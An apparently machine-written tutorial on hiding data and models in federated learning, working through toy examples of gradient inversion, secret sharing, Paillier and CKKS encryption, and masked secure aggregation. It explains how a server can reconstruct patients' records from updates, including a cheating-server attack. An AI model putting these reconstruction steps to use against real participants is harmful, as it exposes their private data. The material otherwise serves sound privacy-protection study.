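# Homomorphic encryption and garbled circuits for hiding models in collaborative learning

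## Collaborative learning and what it means to hide a model

In collaborative learning, several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The usual examples are hospitals that are not allowed to pool patient records and phones whose owners would rather not upload what they type. A model here is a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's predictions fit the data. In federated learning, the most common arrangement, a central server sends the current weights to the participants, each participant improves them using its own data, and the server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

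The data stay with the participants, but what they send back depends on the data and can sometimes reveal them. The model's weights are also sent, and anyone with a copy can use it, sell it or study it for weaknesses. Two cryptographic tools can hide some of this information. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add or multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A garbled circuit is a scrambled version of a calculation that one party prepares and another carries out without seeing the values inside. How much either tool helps depends on what one wants to hide and from whom, which is easiest to see in a round of training that hides nothing.

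### One round of federated averaging

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, want to predict how many days a patient will stay (y) from one laboratory value (x). Their model has two weights, a slope w and an offset b, and predicts y = wx + b. The server starts the round by sending each hospital w = 1.0 and b = 0.0.

Hospital A has a single record, with x = 3 and y = 5. The model predicts 3, so its error is −2. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is half the squared error. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It equals the error times x for w and the error alone for b, so here it is (−6, −2). A subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the weights (the tenth is the learning rate) and gets w = 1.6 and b = 0.2. B and C each do the same with the average gradient over their own records.

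| Hospital | Records | Share of all records | Returned w | Returned b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.2 |

The server weights each reply by its sender's share of the records:

w = 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.34

b = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.04

The pair (1.34, −0.04) is the new global model, and the next round starts from it. The changed weights each hospital sent are called its update. Some systems send the gradient instead, but here anyone who knows the starting weights and the learning rate can compute one from the other.

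Real systems have millions of weights or more, and the server usually picks a random fraction of the participants for each round. Each chosen participant takes many small steps before replying. McMahan and colleagues found that federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the one-step version, called FedSGD.

### The same round without a server

Peers can also exchange messages directly. In the standard procedure, described in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022), each participant takes its local step, sends the resulting weights to its neighbours, receives theirs, and averages them equally with its own.

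If the three hospitals are connected in a line with B in the middle, A averages its own weights with B's and gets (1.4, 0.15). C does the same and gets (1.3, −0.05). B averages all three sets of weights and gets (1.4, 0.03). The hospitals now have three local models instead of a single global one, and these models become more similar over the rounds. Contributions are diluted as they travel, so in a line of five peers, an update from one end reaches the other with a weight of 1/54. In gossip learning, a looser variant, each peer contacts one randomly chosen neighbour at a time. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) credits this with keeping training going when some devices drop out.

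Removing the server also removes the barrier between participants. In federated averaging, A sees only the average and never B's reply, whereas in the line, B receives the exact weights of both A and C. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that peer-to-peer learning lets any participant do what a server could, including reconstruct a neighbour's training data. Existing protections make it as private as federated learning only if every peer connects to every other, which removes the efficiency that made the arrangement attractive.

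### What an update gives away

The server in the example can work out hospital A's patient record from the model update. It sent (1.0, 0.0) and got back (1.6, 0.2), so the change is (0.6, 0.2). Dividing the first number by the second gives the laboratory value, 3. The server can then use the learning rate to find the error, −2, and from that the length of stay, 5 days. This works because A had only one record. For B, the same division gives 2, a blend of four patients' laboratory values. For C, it gives −2, which may lie outside the range of any real laboratory value, because errors of opposite sign can make the blend take any value.

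Recovering training data from updates in this way is called gradient inversion. McMahan and colleagues noted a simple case in a footnote, where a model counts words and the non-zero entries in a phone's gradient show exactly which words its owner typed. Later attacks are roughly of two kinds. Some search for the data by guessing an input, computing the gradient it would produce, and adjusting the guess until that gradient matches the real one. Others calculate the data directly, as in the division above. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), attacks now extend to large batches, leakage that builds up over many rounds, and text from language models.

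*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) repeats this division to recover more examples from a batch. A neural network's first layer consists of many units like the toy model, each with its own weights and offset. With the common ReLU design, a unit is on only when its result is positive, and an example that leaves a unit off adds nothing to that unit's gradient. If exactly one example in the batch switches a unit on, division recovers that example. Earlier attacks stopped there, but this one subtracts the recovered example's contribution from the whole gradient, which leaves other units with only one example unaccounted for, and repeats. The server can compute each contribution because it has the model. It finds the example's label by trying every class and keeping the one that reproduces the observed gradient.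 The same check rejects results that blend several examples.

They tested this on a two-layer network with 1,000 first-layer units, using the gradient of one batch from one FedSGD round. A server that only observed the gradient recovered on average 99.7% of the pictures in ImageNet batches of 64, 94.7% in batches of 128 and 17.5% in batches of 256. Handwritten digits were harder to recover, with 48.4% recovered in batches of 64 and under 2% in batches of 128. A server that cheated by setting the first-layer offsets to control how many examples switch each unit on recovered 98% of the pictures in ImageNet batches of 300, without any data of its own. Unusual examples are the easiest to recover because they switch on units that few other examples do. In a medical dataset, these may well be the patients who are easiest to identify.

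The attack works only if every input feeds every unit in the first layer and the update comes from a single step; Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave its extension to federated averaging for future work. Their tests of the watching server also used freshly initialised first-layer weights. The server needs one participant's gradient by itself. The sum of ten gradients from batches of 64 would in effect be the gradient of one batch of 640, and at a batch size of 600 the watching server recovered just 1.9% of the ImageNet pictures. That is a fair argument for secure aggregation, the general name for protocols that reveal the sum of the updates but no single update. The argument is weaker if the server cheats, because the cheating server still recovered 58.9% at that size.

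Researchers dispute how much of this carries over to deployed systems. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) ran search attacks against modern image classifiers and object detectors, with a server that follows the rules, and judged reconstruction improbable even for a batch of one picture. They did not test direct calculation, cheating servers or attackers with a generative model of the participants' data, so their result does not contradict the cascade results. The kind of network probably matters most. Modern image models rarely begin with the kind of layer the cascade needs, while models for tables of patient data often do. In the cascade tests, the watching server completely recovered batches of 64 from the only tabular dataset, which contained motion readings from phones.

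Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project that went no further because of this doubt. Two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital, and the country's privacy authority concluded that the weights they exchanged might expose patients' data through gradient inversion. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish regulators have since become more favorable to federated learning.

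### Three things to hide

A single update needs to be hidden from whoever receives it, because gradient inversion can reconstruct training data from the update. The recipients are the server in federated learning and the neighbours in a peer-to-peer network. Outsiders who tap the line are a smaller problem, since ordinary connection encryption stops them.

The global model may need to be hidden from the participants themselves between rounds. Each participant gets a new copy in every round it joins, and a company that has paid for the model may not want to give copies to thousands of strangers. In other projects, the participants own the model together and want to hide it from the firm that runs the server. Intermediate models also leak data. Suppose A and C share their contributions after the round and know how many records B has. They subtract those contributions, 0.16 and 0.70, from the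 global w of 1.34 to get 0.48, then divide by B's share of 0.4 to get 1.2, the w that B sent. Hiding the individual updates from the server would not have prevented this.

The finished model needs to be hidden from outsiders and sometimes from participants. Besides the theft itself, a stolen copy makes further attacks easier because its holder can probe it freely. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, gives the example of searching the weights for inputs that produce unexpected outputs. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* raises the same concern about models whose weights anyone can download. Encryption during training helps little once the model is in use, since a customer can train an imitation on its answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale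 AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

### Who might cheat, and how

Cryptographers classify attackers by what they are willing to do. A semi-honest party, such as the server that divided A's two numbers, follows the protocol but keeps everything it receives and learns what it can. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, for instance by sending doctored weights.

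*Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that participants can detect the known attacks that use doctored weights by running a statistical check on the weights they receive before training on them. The check predates the cascade attack by more than a year, so it is unclear how well it would detect doctored offsets. It also requires participants to read the weights, which they cannot do in a system designed to hide the model from them.

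Collusion means that several parties, possibly including the server, share what they see, as A and C did. Many protocols assume that it does not happen. *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (2026), for example, offers its guarantee against semi-honest peers "without collusion", and part of the guarantee covers only peers with more than one neighbour, which excludes A and C at the ends of their line. A large number of participants is not reliable protection either, because a malicious server could simulate many fake devices, as Kairouz and colleagues warn. The server would then know every update in the sum except the targeted one.

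Secret sharing, a basic tool for spreading trust, splits a number into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. For example, hospitals A, B and C can use it to add their returned values of w, which are 16, 12 and 14 in tenths, keeping only the last two digits of every sum. A sends a random number, 71, to one server and 45 to a second, because 71 + 45 = 116, which leaves 16. Either piece alone is equally consistent with every possible secret. B splits its 12 into 38 and 74, and C splits its 14 into 90 and 24. The first server adds up its pieces and gets 99, and the second gets 43. Together they have 142, which leaves the correct sum, 42, and neither server has seen any hospital's value. If the two servers collude, they can recover every hospital's value.

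Shamir's scheme lets the designer choose how many pieces it takes. To let any two of three holders recover 16, draw a line with a random slope that has height 16 at zero, and give each holder a different point on it. Two points fix the line and therefore the 16. One point is compatible with any height at zero. A curve of degree t in place of the line raises the requirement to t + 1 points. (In practice the arithmetic runs modulo a prime number, so that a single point really does reveal nothing.)

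### The trusted third party as a yardstick

Cryptographers judge a protocol's security by comparing it with an imaginary arrangement in which all parties give their inputs to a trustworthy outsider, who does the calculation and returns to each party only its agreed output. This avoids relying on a list of bad outcomes to prevent, which might miss one. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, an early formal treatment, describes the common aim as a protocol that is "just as good" as this ideal process. This means that for every attacker against the real protocol, there must be an attacker in the imaginary arrangement who achieves the same effect. Since an attacker in the imaginary arrangement can only choose its own inputs and read its own outputs, an attacker against the real protocol can achieve no more than that allows.

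For the three hospitals, the standard requires at least three properties. Privacy means that A learns only (1.34, −0.04) and whatever follows from it. Correctness means that nobody can get A to accept a different pair as the average of the hospitals' inputs. Guaranteed delivery means that nobody can prevent A from getting the result.

Of the three guarantees, designers most often give up delivery of the output. If most parties are honest and can broadcast to one another, protocols exist that provide all three for any function. Otherwise, Cohen and Lindell (2016) note in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, guaranteed delivery is not always possible, and neither is fairness, the weaker guarantee that cheaters get the output only if the honest parties do. Many practical protocols therefore provide only malicious security with abort. A cheater learns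 nothing extra and cannot make anyone accept a wrong result, but it can stop the computation, possibly after seeing the output.

Even the imaginary outsider would not solve every problem. It would accept any weights a participant submitted, including false ones meant to spoil the model or plant a behaviour in it, an attack called poisoning. It would also return a correct average, from which A and C could still work out B's weights. A protocol can therefore meet the standard in full and still leave B exposed, because the leak comes from the output that everyone agreed to reveal.

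### Concealing the model while it trains

Most early work on privacy in federated learning concerned the participants' data. The standard statement of the problem of hiding the model itself is a short passage headed "Concealing the Iterates" in the 2019 survey by Kairouz and colleagues. An iterate is the model after a round of training. In typical systems, the server and the next round's participants can see each iterate, and the survey sketches two ways to change that.

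The first approach relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The server checks that the right training code is running inside a participant's sealed region, then sends the weights encrypted so that only that region can decrypt them. Many phones have no such region, or one too weak for training.

The server can instead encrypt the weights with a homomorphic scheme and keep the key. Each participant computes its update on the encrypted weights and sends back the result, without being able to read either the weights or the result. Kairouz and colleagues saw two problems with this approach. First, because the server has the key, it could decrypt a single update and invert it unless something forces it to combine the updates first. Second, the approach was slow. In 2019, even the best systems needed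 a great deal of computation for one round on a deep network.

Hiding the model from the server as well requires someone else to hold the decryption key. The survey suggested the analyst who commissioned the model, a trusted third party, or the participants, with each participant holding a share of the key. The key holders would then have to take part in the decryption and could ensure that it happens only once. This moves the trust from the server to the key holders, and the survey still listed strong protection against an adversarial server as a significant open problem.

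The table compares who can normally read what, on the assumption that everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes.

| Arrangement | A single update | The model between rounds | The finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | The server | The server and the participants in the round | The server and anyone it gives the model to |
| Federated averaging with secure aggregation | Only its sender | The server and the participants in the round | The server and anyone it gives the model to |
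| Peers without a server | The sender and its neighbours | Each peer reads its own version and its neighbours' updated weights | Every peer |
| Weights encrypted, key with the server | The server, unless something forces it to combine updates first | The server | The server and anyone it gives the model to |
| Weights encrypted, key shared among the participants | Nobody | Nobody | Whoever the key holders decrypt it for |

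## Adding encrypted updates on a server that cannot read them

In the hospitals' round of federated averaging, the server multiplies each reply by the hospital's share of the records, which it already knows, and adds up the results. It never multiplies one hospital's numbers by another's. An encryption scheme that allows only addition is therefore enough to hide the updates from the server, since multiplying by a known whole number is repeated addition. Such schemes are older and simpler than those that allow any calculation. The standard example comes from *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes* (Paillier, 1999).

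### Paillier encryption

In Paillier's scheme, anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. All the arithmetic is modular, meaning that the result of each step is the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus.

Key generation starts by multiplying two prime numbers of the same length, p and q, to get n. The private key, λ, is the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1. The public key is n and a number g, usually n + 1. With p = 5 and q = 7, n is 35, λ is 12 (the least common multiple of 4 and 6) and g is 36. Ciphertexts are remainders modulo n², which is 1,225 in this example.

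To encrypt a whole number m smaller than n, pick a random r that has no factor in common with n and compute

c = g^m × r^n mod n²

The first factor encodes the message and the second hides it. For m = 3 and r = 2, 36³ leaves a remainder of 106 and 2³⁵ leaves a remainder of 18. Their product is 1,908, which leaves a remainder of 683, the ciphertext. For m = 4 and r = 3, the factors are 141 and 607, and the ciphertext is 1,062.

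A server that has only these two ciphertexts can add the hidden numbers by multiplying:

683 × 1,062 mod 1,225 = 146

The product is (36³ × 2³⁵) × (36⁴ × 3³⁵) = 36⁷ × 6³⁵, which is the encryption of 7 with r = 6. The messages are exponents of g, and multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents.

The holder of λ decrypts 146 in three steps:

1. Raise it to the power λ. 146¹² leaves 491.
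2. Subtract 1 and divide by n. 490 / 35 = 14.
3. Divide by λ, modulo n. The answer is the number that gives 14 when multiplied by 12, which is 7, because 84 leaves 14 modulo 35.

The first step removes the disguise because r^(nλ) equals 1 modulo n² for every permitted r. This leaves (1 + n)^(mλ), which expands to 1 + mλn plus terms that are multiples of n² and so vanish. For m = 7, the result is 1 + 7 × 12 × 35 = 2,941, which is 491 modulo 1,225. The second and third steps then remove the 1, the n and the λ to recover m.

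Anyone who can factor n can compute λ. Factoring 35 is trivial, so NCC Group's *The Paillier Cryptosystem with Applications to Threshold ECDSA* (2023) recommends an n of at least 3,072 bits, or about 925 decimal digits. Without the random r, 3 would always encrypt to 106, and the server could encrypt every plausible weight with the public key and look for a match. Each encryption also needs its own independent r. NCC Group gives the example of two values of r that are inverses of each other, such as 2 and 18 with the toy key, since 2 × 18 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 35. Multiplying the two ciphertexts then cancels the random factors, and anyone can read the sum.

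The property that lets the server add encrypted updates also lets it tamper with them. If the server multiplies 683, which encrypts 3, by 36 modulo 1225, it gets 88, which decrypts to 4. It does this without learning either hidden value, and the change can't be detected from the ciphertext.

### Turning fractional weights into whole numbers

Paillier messages are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, while weights are fractions and often negative. Participants therefore multiply each weight by an agreed scale and round it. With a scale of 10, the three hospitals' values of b (0.2, 0.1 and −0.2) become 2, 1 and −2. With n = 35, Hospital C encodes −2 as 33, because 33 + 2 = 35, which counts as zero.

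The server then weights these numbers by the hospitals' record counts of 1, 4 and 5. It raises each ciphertext to the power of its hospital's count, which multiplies the hidden number by that count, and then multiplies the three results together. The hidden total is 2 + 4 + 165 = 171, which leaves 31 modulo n. Whoever decrypts it reads any number above half of n as negative, so 31 means −4. Dividing by 10 to undo the scaling to tenths, and by 10 again for the total number of records, gives −0.04, the same b as in the unencrypted round.

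The toy key is too small for w. The correct total is 16 + 48 + 70 = 134, but decryption gives 29, which is interpreted as −6. The hospitals would therefore adopt a slope of −0.06 instead of 1.34, with no error message. A real key leaves ample room, but the designer still has to choose a scale at which no possible total reaches half of n.

In *Research on medical data security sharing scheme based on homomorphic encryption*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022) had institutions encrypt model parameters with the Paillier scheme and upload them to a server, which combined them.

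### Lattice-based ciphertexts

Newer systems mostly use a different family of schemes, whose security rests on Ring-LWE, a problem about high-dimensional lattices. Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, give two reasons that apply here. A large quantum computer could break Paillier by factoring n but is not known to break Ring-LWE, and some lattice schemes put many numbers into one ciphertext.

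A Ring-LWE ciphertext has two parts, u and v. As Ko (2025), in *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, sets out (with different letters), the encrypting party picks u at random and computes

v = u·s + Δ·m + e mod q

Here s is the secret key, m is the message and e is a small random error called noise. The scale factor Δ makes the message large enough to separate from the noise. The product u·s masks the message. Although u is public, only someone who knows s can compute the product and subtract it.

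Each letter except Δ and q stands for a list of numbers, written as the coefficients of a polynomial. In a small example with two coefficients, hospital A's w and b, which are 16 and 2 when measured in tenths, become 16 + 2x. Polynomials add and multiply as in school algebra, except that x² counts as −1, which keeps every product to two coefficients. The example uses q = 1,000, Δ = 10 and s = 1 − x. The last column is the sum of the first two, modulo 1,000.

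| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message m | 16 + 2x | 12 + x | 28 + 3x |
| Noise e | 2 − x | 1 + 2x | 3 + x |
| Random part u (sent) | 412 + 87x | 730 + 255x | 142 + 342x |
| Mask u·s | 499 + 675x | 985 + 525x | 484 + 200x |
| Masked message v (sent) | 661 + 694x | 106 + 537x | 767 + 231x |

The server receives only the two rows marked as sent, and adds them. A key holder multiplies the summed u by s to get the mask, subtracts it from the summed v and gets 283 + 31x. Rounding each coefficient to the nearest ten removes the noise, and dividing by Δ gives 28 + 3x, so a single addition has summed both weights.

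Without noise, an attacker who knew a few of the messages could work out the key s with ordinary algebra. The noise makes this a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, provided the polynomials are long enough. The miniature example has only nine possible keys, because s has two coefficients and Ko draws each from −1, 0 and 1. Real schemes use thousands of coefficients.

Adding ciphertexts also adds their noise. Rounding recovers the message only while every coefficient of the total noise stays below Δ/2, which is 5 here. Because random errors partly cancel, the noise typically grows only with the square root of the number of ciphertexts, so a sum of 100 updates has about ten times the noise of one.

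Multiplying a ciphertext by a known number multiplies its noise by the same number. Suppose the server multiplies hospital B's ciphertext by 4 because the hospital has four records. The noise becomes 4 + 8x, and after removing the mask the key holder has 484 + 48x. This rounds to 480 + 50x, so b comes out as 5 instead of 4, and, as with Paillier's overflow, the key holder gets no warning of the error.

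Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder still. Removing the mask from each gives v₁ − u₁s and v₂ − u₂s, and their product contains a term in s², so the result has three parts instead of two. The key holder publishes an encrypted form of s² in advance, called an evaluation key, which the server uses to reduce the result to two parts. Multiplication also multiplies each ciphertext's noise by the other's message. In the first coefficients above, A has 160 with noise 2 and B has 120 with noise 1. Treated as single numbers, their product is 162 × 121 = 19,602 with noise and 19,200 without it, so errors of 2 and 1 become an error of 402.

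### CKKS

Huang and colleagues consider CKKS, named after its inventors' initials, the best scheme for machine learning. Cheon, Kim and colleagues observed in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* that most real data already contain errors and that computers round them anyway. CKKS therefore treats the noise as one more rounding error instead of trying to remove it.

In the miniature example, a CKKS-style decryption of hospital A's ciphertext would skip the rounding, so 162 + 19x at a scale of 100 would give weights of 1.62 and 0.19 instead of 1.6 and 0.2. With a realistic scale, the error is so small that it should hardly affect training.

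When the server multiplies two values, it also multiplies their scales. The product 19,602 therefore has a scale of 100 × 100, and every further round of multiplication would double the number of digits. To prevent this, CKKS divides the whole ciphertext by 100 after each multiplication, a step called rescaling. This leaves 196, which represents 1.96 (the correct product is 1.92), and cuts the error from 402 to about 4. Rescaling also shrinks the modulus q by a factor of 100, so a ciphertext can be rescaled only a limited number of times.

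With a 40-bit scale, ten successive squarings would need a modulus of about 41,000 bits without rescaling, but only about 440 bits with it. Cheon and colleagues proved that the encrypted calculation loses at most one more bit of precision than the same calculation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

CKKS also packs numbers differently from the miniature, which put one weight in each coefficient. That works for addition, but multiplying two polynomials mixes their coefficients. CKKS instead uses a polynomial whose values at certain fixed points are the numbers to be packed. Adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their values at each point, so numbers in different positions don't mix. The points are complex numbers at which x^N equals −1, where N is the number of coefficients, so replacing x^N with −1 to keep products short does not change the values at those points.

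Half of these points are mirror images of the other half, so a polynomial can hold N/2 independent values. A polynomial with 8,192 coefficients holds 4,096 weights, so a model with a million weights fits into 245 ciphertexts, and the server adds 4,096 pairs of weights at a time.

### Partially, levelled and fully homomorphic schemes

Cryptographers classify homomorphic encryption schemes by which calculations they allow on encrypted numbers, and how many. Paillier is partially homomorphic because it allows any number of additions but cannot multiply two encrypted numbers. A levelled scheme allows both operations, but the designer's choice of q limits the number of successive multiplications. CKKS, as first published, is levelled. A fully homomorphic scheme has no such limit because it includes bootstrapping, a computationally intensive step that refreshes a ciphertext so that it can be multiplied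 again.

The same scheme may appear under two of these names, which can be misleading. Huang and colleagues list CKKS as fully homomorphic, together with BFV and BGV, which calculate exactly on whole numbers, and TFHE, which works on single bits. All four are fully homomorphic when bootstrapping is added. A server that only averages updates does not need bootstrapping, because it performs many additions and at most one multiplication by a known number. Both Paillier and a small levelled version of CKKS can handle these operations.

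### The protocol of Phong and colleagues

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) brought additive encryption into joint training of neural networks. Phong and colleagues started from an earlier system by Shokri and Shmatikov, in which participants sent unencrypted gradients to a server, and pointed out that a semi-honest server could learn about the training data from those gradients. For a single unit, the server can do this with the same division that exposed hospital A's patient. Their protocol uses additive encryption to prevent this leak.

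1. The participants jointly create one pair of keys. Every participant holds the private key, and the server gets only the public key.
2. One participant chooses the starting weights, encrypts them and sends them to the server.
3. A participant who is ready to train downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them.
4. It computes the gradient on some of its own data, multiplies it by minus the learning rate, encrypts the result and uploads it.
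5. The server adds this ciphertext to the encrypted weights it is storing. The sum is an encryption of the improved weights, which the next participant downloads.

In the hospitals' example, the server would start with encryptions of 10 and 0 (w = 1.0 and b = 0.0, in tenths). Hospital A decrypts them, trains, and uploads encryptions of 6 and 2. The server adds these to the stored values, which become encryptions of 16 and 2. It keeps a running total rather than averaging at the end of each round, because participants do not wait for each other. Since the arithmetic on encrypted numbers matches ordinary training apart from rounding, Phong and colleagues could promise the same accuracy as the unencrypted system.

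The server cannot read the updates or the global model, during or after training, but it can record who sends data, when, and how much. This suits hospitals that share a server rented from a cloud firm they do not fully trust, because an employee of the firm who copied the entire disk would get neither patient data nor a usable model.

Every participant, however, reads the global model each time it trains, so the protocol does not prevent a participant from copying it. Participants also share the same private key, so any of them could decrypt another's upload if it obtained the ciphertext. They therefore send their uploads to the server over separate encrypted connections. But if even one participant colludes with the server, by sharing the key or decrypting what the server passes on, every update is exposed.

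The running total also lets one hospital recover another's data without collusion. Suppose hospital B downloads the weights just before and just after hospital A's step. It decrypts (1.0, 0.0) and then (1.6, 0.2), the same numbers from which the server recovered A's patient record in the unencrypted round. B has to know that no other update arrived in between, which is certain with only two participants but depends on chance with hundreds. Adding up a whole round of updates before anyone downloads the result makes this much harder, and encrypted versions of federated averaging work this way.

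### Masks that cancel

Protocols that don't use homomorphic encryption can also let a server compute the sum of users' updates without being able to recover any individual update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes one designed at Google for phones that jointly train a model to predict the next word a user will type. A single update can reveal the words a user typed, but the server learns from the sum only that somebody typed them.

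Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. The hospitals' values of w, in tenths and multiplied by their record counts, are again 16, 48 and 70. All arithmetic is modulo 1,000. A and B agree on 312, A and C on 905, and B and C on 540.

| Hospital | Value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | + 312 + 905 | 233 |
| B | 48 | − 312 + 540 | 276 |
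| C | 70 | − 905 − 540 | 625 |

Each of the three numbers sent looks random. Their sum is 1,134, which leaves 134, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. The server divides this by 100 to get the new w, 1.34.

Phones often lose their connection, and then the masks no longer cancel. If C drops out before it replies, the server has 233 + 276 = 509, which still contains the two masks that A and B share with C. So before anyone replies, each participant splits its secrets into pieces with Shamir's scheme and distributes the pieces among the others. If C then drops out, the remaining participants send the server their pieces of C's secrets, and the server reconstructs C's masks and removes them.

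This repair can expose C's value if its reply was merely late. The server then has both the reply, 625, and the masks that protected it, and 625 + 905 + 540 leaves 70, C's true value. Bonawitz and colleagues solved this with a second mask. C also adds a private random number, say 222, and sends 847 instead of 625. The other participants hold pieces of this number too. For each participant, the server can ask for the pieces of the shared masks if the participant has dropped out, or the pieces of the private mask if it has replied, but honest participants never reveal both. If C's reply arrives late, the server can recover only 292, which is 70 plus the private mask.

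A model with a million weights needs a million masks for each pair of phones. To avoid sending them, each pair agrees on one short secret and expands it into the random-looking numbers it needs. With 1,024 phones and about a million weights, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. The protocol still works if up to a third of the phones drop out.

The number of participants needed to rebuild a secret depends on what the server might do. For a semi-honest server, Bonawitz and colleagues required more than half. A malicious server could tell some participants that C has dropped out and others that C has replied, to try to collect enough pieces of both kinds. Against such a server, the threshold rises to two thirds, or to four fifths if the server can also read the memory of a limited number of phones.

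All three cases assume that the phones follow the protocol and that the server is honest during the first key exchange. The phones cannot recognise one another and exchange their first keys through the server, which could impersonate each to the others and read everything. Bonawitz and colleagues accepted this risk on the grounds that the code for this step is short enough for outsiders to audit. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Marcedone, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) later gave a fuller treatment, proving the protocol private against semi-honest and malicious servers, no matter which participants drop out or when.

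### Which threat each design answers

Both designs prevent a semi-honest server from reading individual updates. They differ mainly in who gets the result. With masks, the server normally sees the sum and therefore the global model. This suits a company training its own keyboard model, but the hospitals that rent a server may want to hide the model from it. Masking could also hide the sum if the participants agreed on another secret number, which one of them would add to its update and all of them would remove from the returned result. The server would then have no model to manage or test.

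| Threat | Phong and colleagues | Cancelling masks |
|---|---|---|
| The server reads a single update | Prevented | Prevented |
| The server copies the global model | Prevented | Not prevented |
| The server colludes with one participant | Exposes every update and the model | Other updates stay hidden if the threshold is high enough |
| A participant copies the global model | Not prevented | Not prevented |
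| The server returns an altered model | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| A participant submits a false update | Not prevented | Not prevented |

The third row follows from how the two designs handle secrets. In Phong and colleagues' design, every participant holds the same private key, which decrypts everything. The masking design has no such key, and a participant who defects can reveal only its own secrets and its pieces of other participants' secrets. Homomorphic encryption systems can come closer to this protection by splitting the private key among several holders.

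Hiding the updates can make false ones harder to stop. Chandran, Önen and Schneider note that defences against poisoning work by clustering or filtering updates, which a server cannot do if it sees only their sum. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) extends secure aggregation so that the server can check that each hidden update stays within a set size. This limits how far one participant can shift the model, but an update within the limit can still be false.

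## What encrypted aggregation costs and how the cost is cut

Encryption adds computation and communication to each round of federated averaging. Each participant has to encrypt its update, send a larger message and later decrypt the result, and the server has to add ciphertexts instead of ordinary numbers.

### Larger messages

Cryptographers call the growth of a message under encryption ciphertext expansion. Take a CKKS ciphertext made of two polynomials with 8,192 coefficients each (a ring degree of 8,192) and a 120-bit modulus. Its size is

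2 × 8,192 × 120 = 1,966,080 bits

or about 246 kB. It holds 4,096 weights, which at the usual four bytes each need 16 kB in the clear, so the message grows 15-fold. Paillier with one weight per ciphertext is far worse. If n has 2,048 bits, a remainder modulo n² has 4,096, which is 128 times the 32 bits of a weight.

The 245 ciphertexts of a million-weight model take up 60 MB, instead of 4 MB unencrypted. A model with seven billion weights needs 420 GB instead of 28 GB. Each participant uploads the encrypted weights in every round and downloads a result of similar size. Over a 100-megabit connection, uploading the larger model would take more than nine hours, compared with 37 minutes without encryption.

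In *FedML-HE*, Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured the overhead of full CKKS encryption for models of many sizes. The tests used three participants and ran on an Intel i7-7700 desktop processor with 32 GB of memory. The times cover aggregation but not training.

| Model | Weights | Update in the clear | Encrypted update | Time in the clear | Time encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 101 | 1.1 kB | 266 kB | 0.001 s | 0.2 s |
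| ResNet-50 (images) | 25.6 million | 98 MB | 1.58 GB | 5.4 s | 46.7 s |
| BERT (text) | 109 million | 418 MB | 6.78 GB | 19.7 s | 136.9 s |
| Llama 2 (text) | 6.74 billion | 13.5 GB | 417 GB | 2,424 s | 13,067 s |

Encryption increases the size of ResNet-50 and BERT about 17-fold, close to the calculated 15. The linear model grows 240-fold because its 101 weights still need a whole ciphertext. Llama 2 grows 31-fold, but only because its unencrypted weights took two bytes each instead of four.

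### Where the time goes

In *MASKCRYPT*, Hu and Li timed each step for DistilGPT2, a small language model with 466 MB of weights. Using CKKS on an Intel i9-9980XE processor, each participant spent about six minutes encrypting its update and three minutes decrypting the result. The server took 7.7 minutes to add the updates of three participants, and its share of the work grows with each additional participant.

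With Paillier, participants do most of the work. *BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) profiled three models in FATE, an industrial federated learning framework that uses Paillier. Participants spent about 60% of each training step encrypting, 20% decrypting, less than 0.5% computing gradients, and nearly all the rest sending data or waiting.

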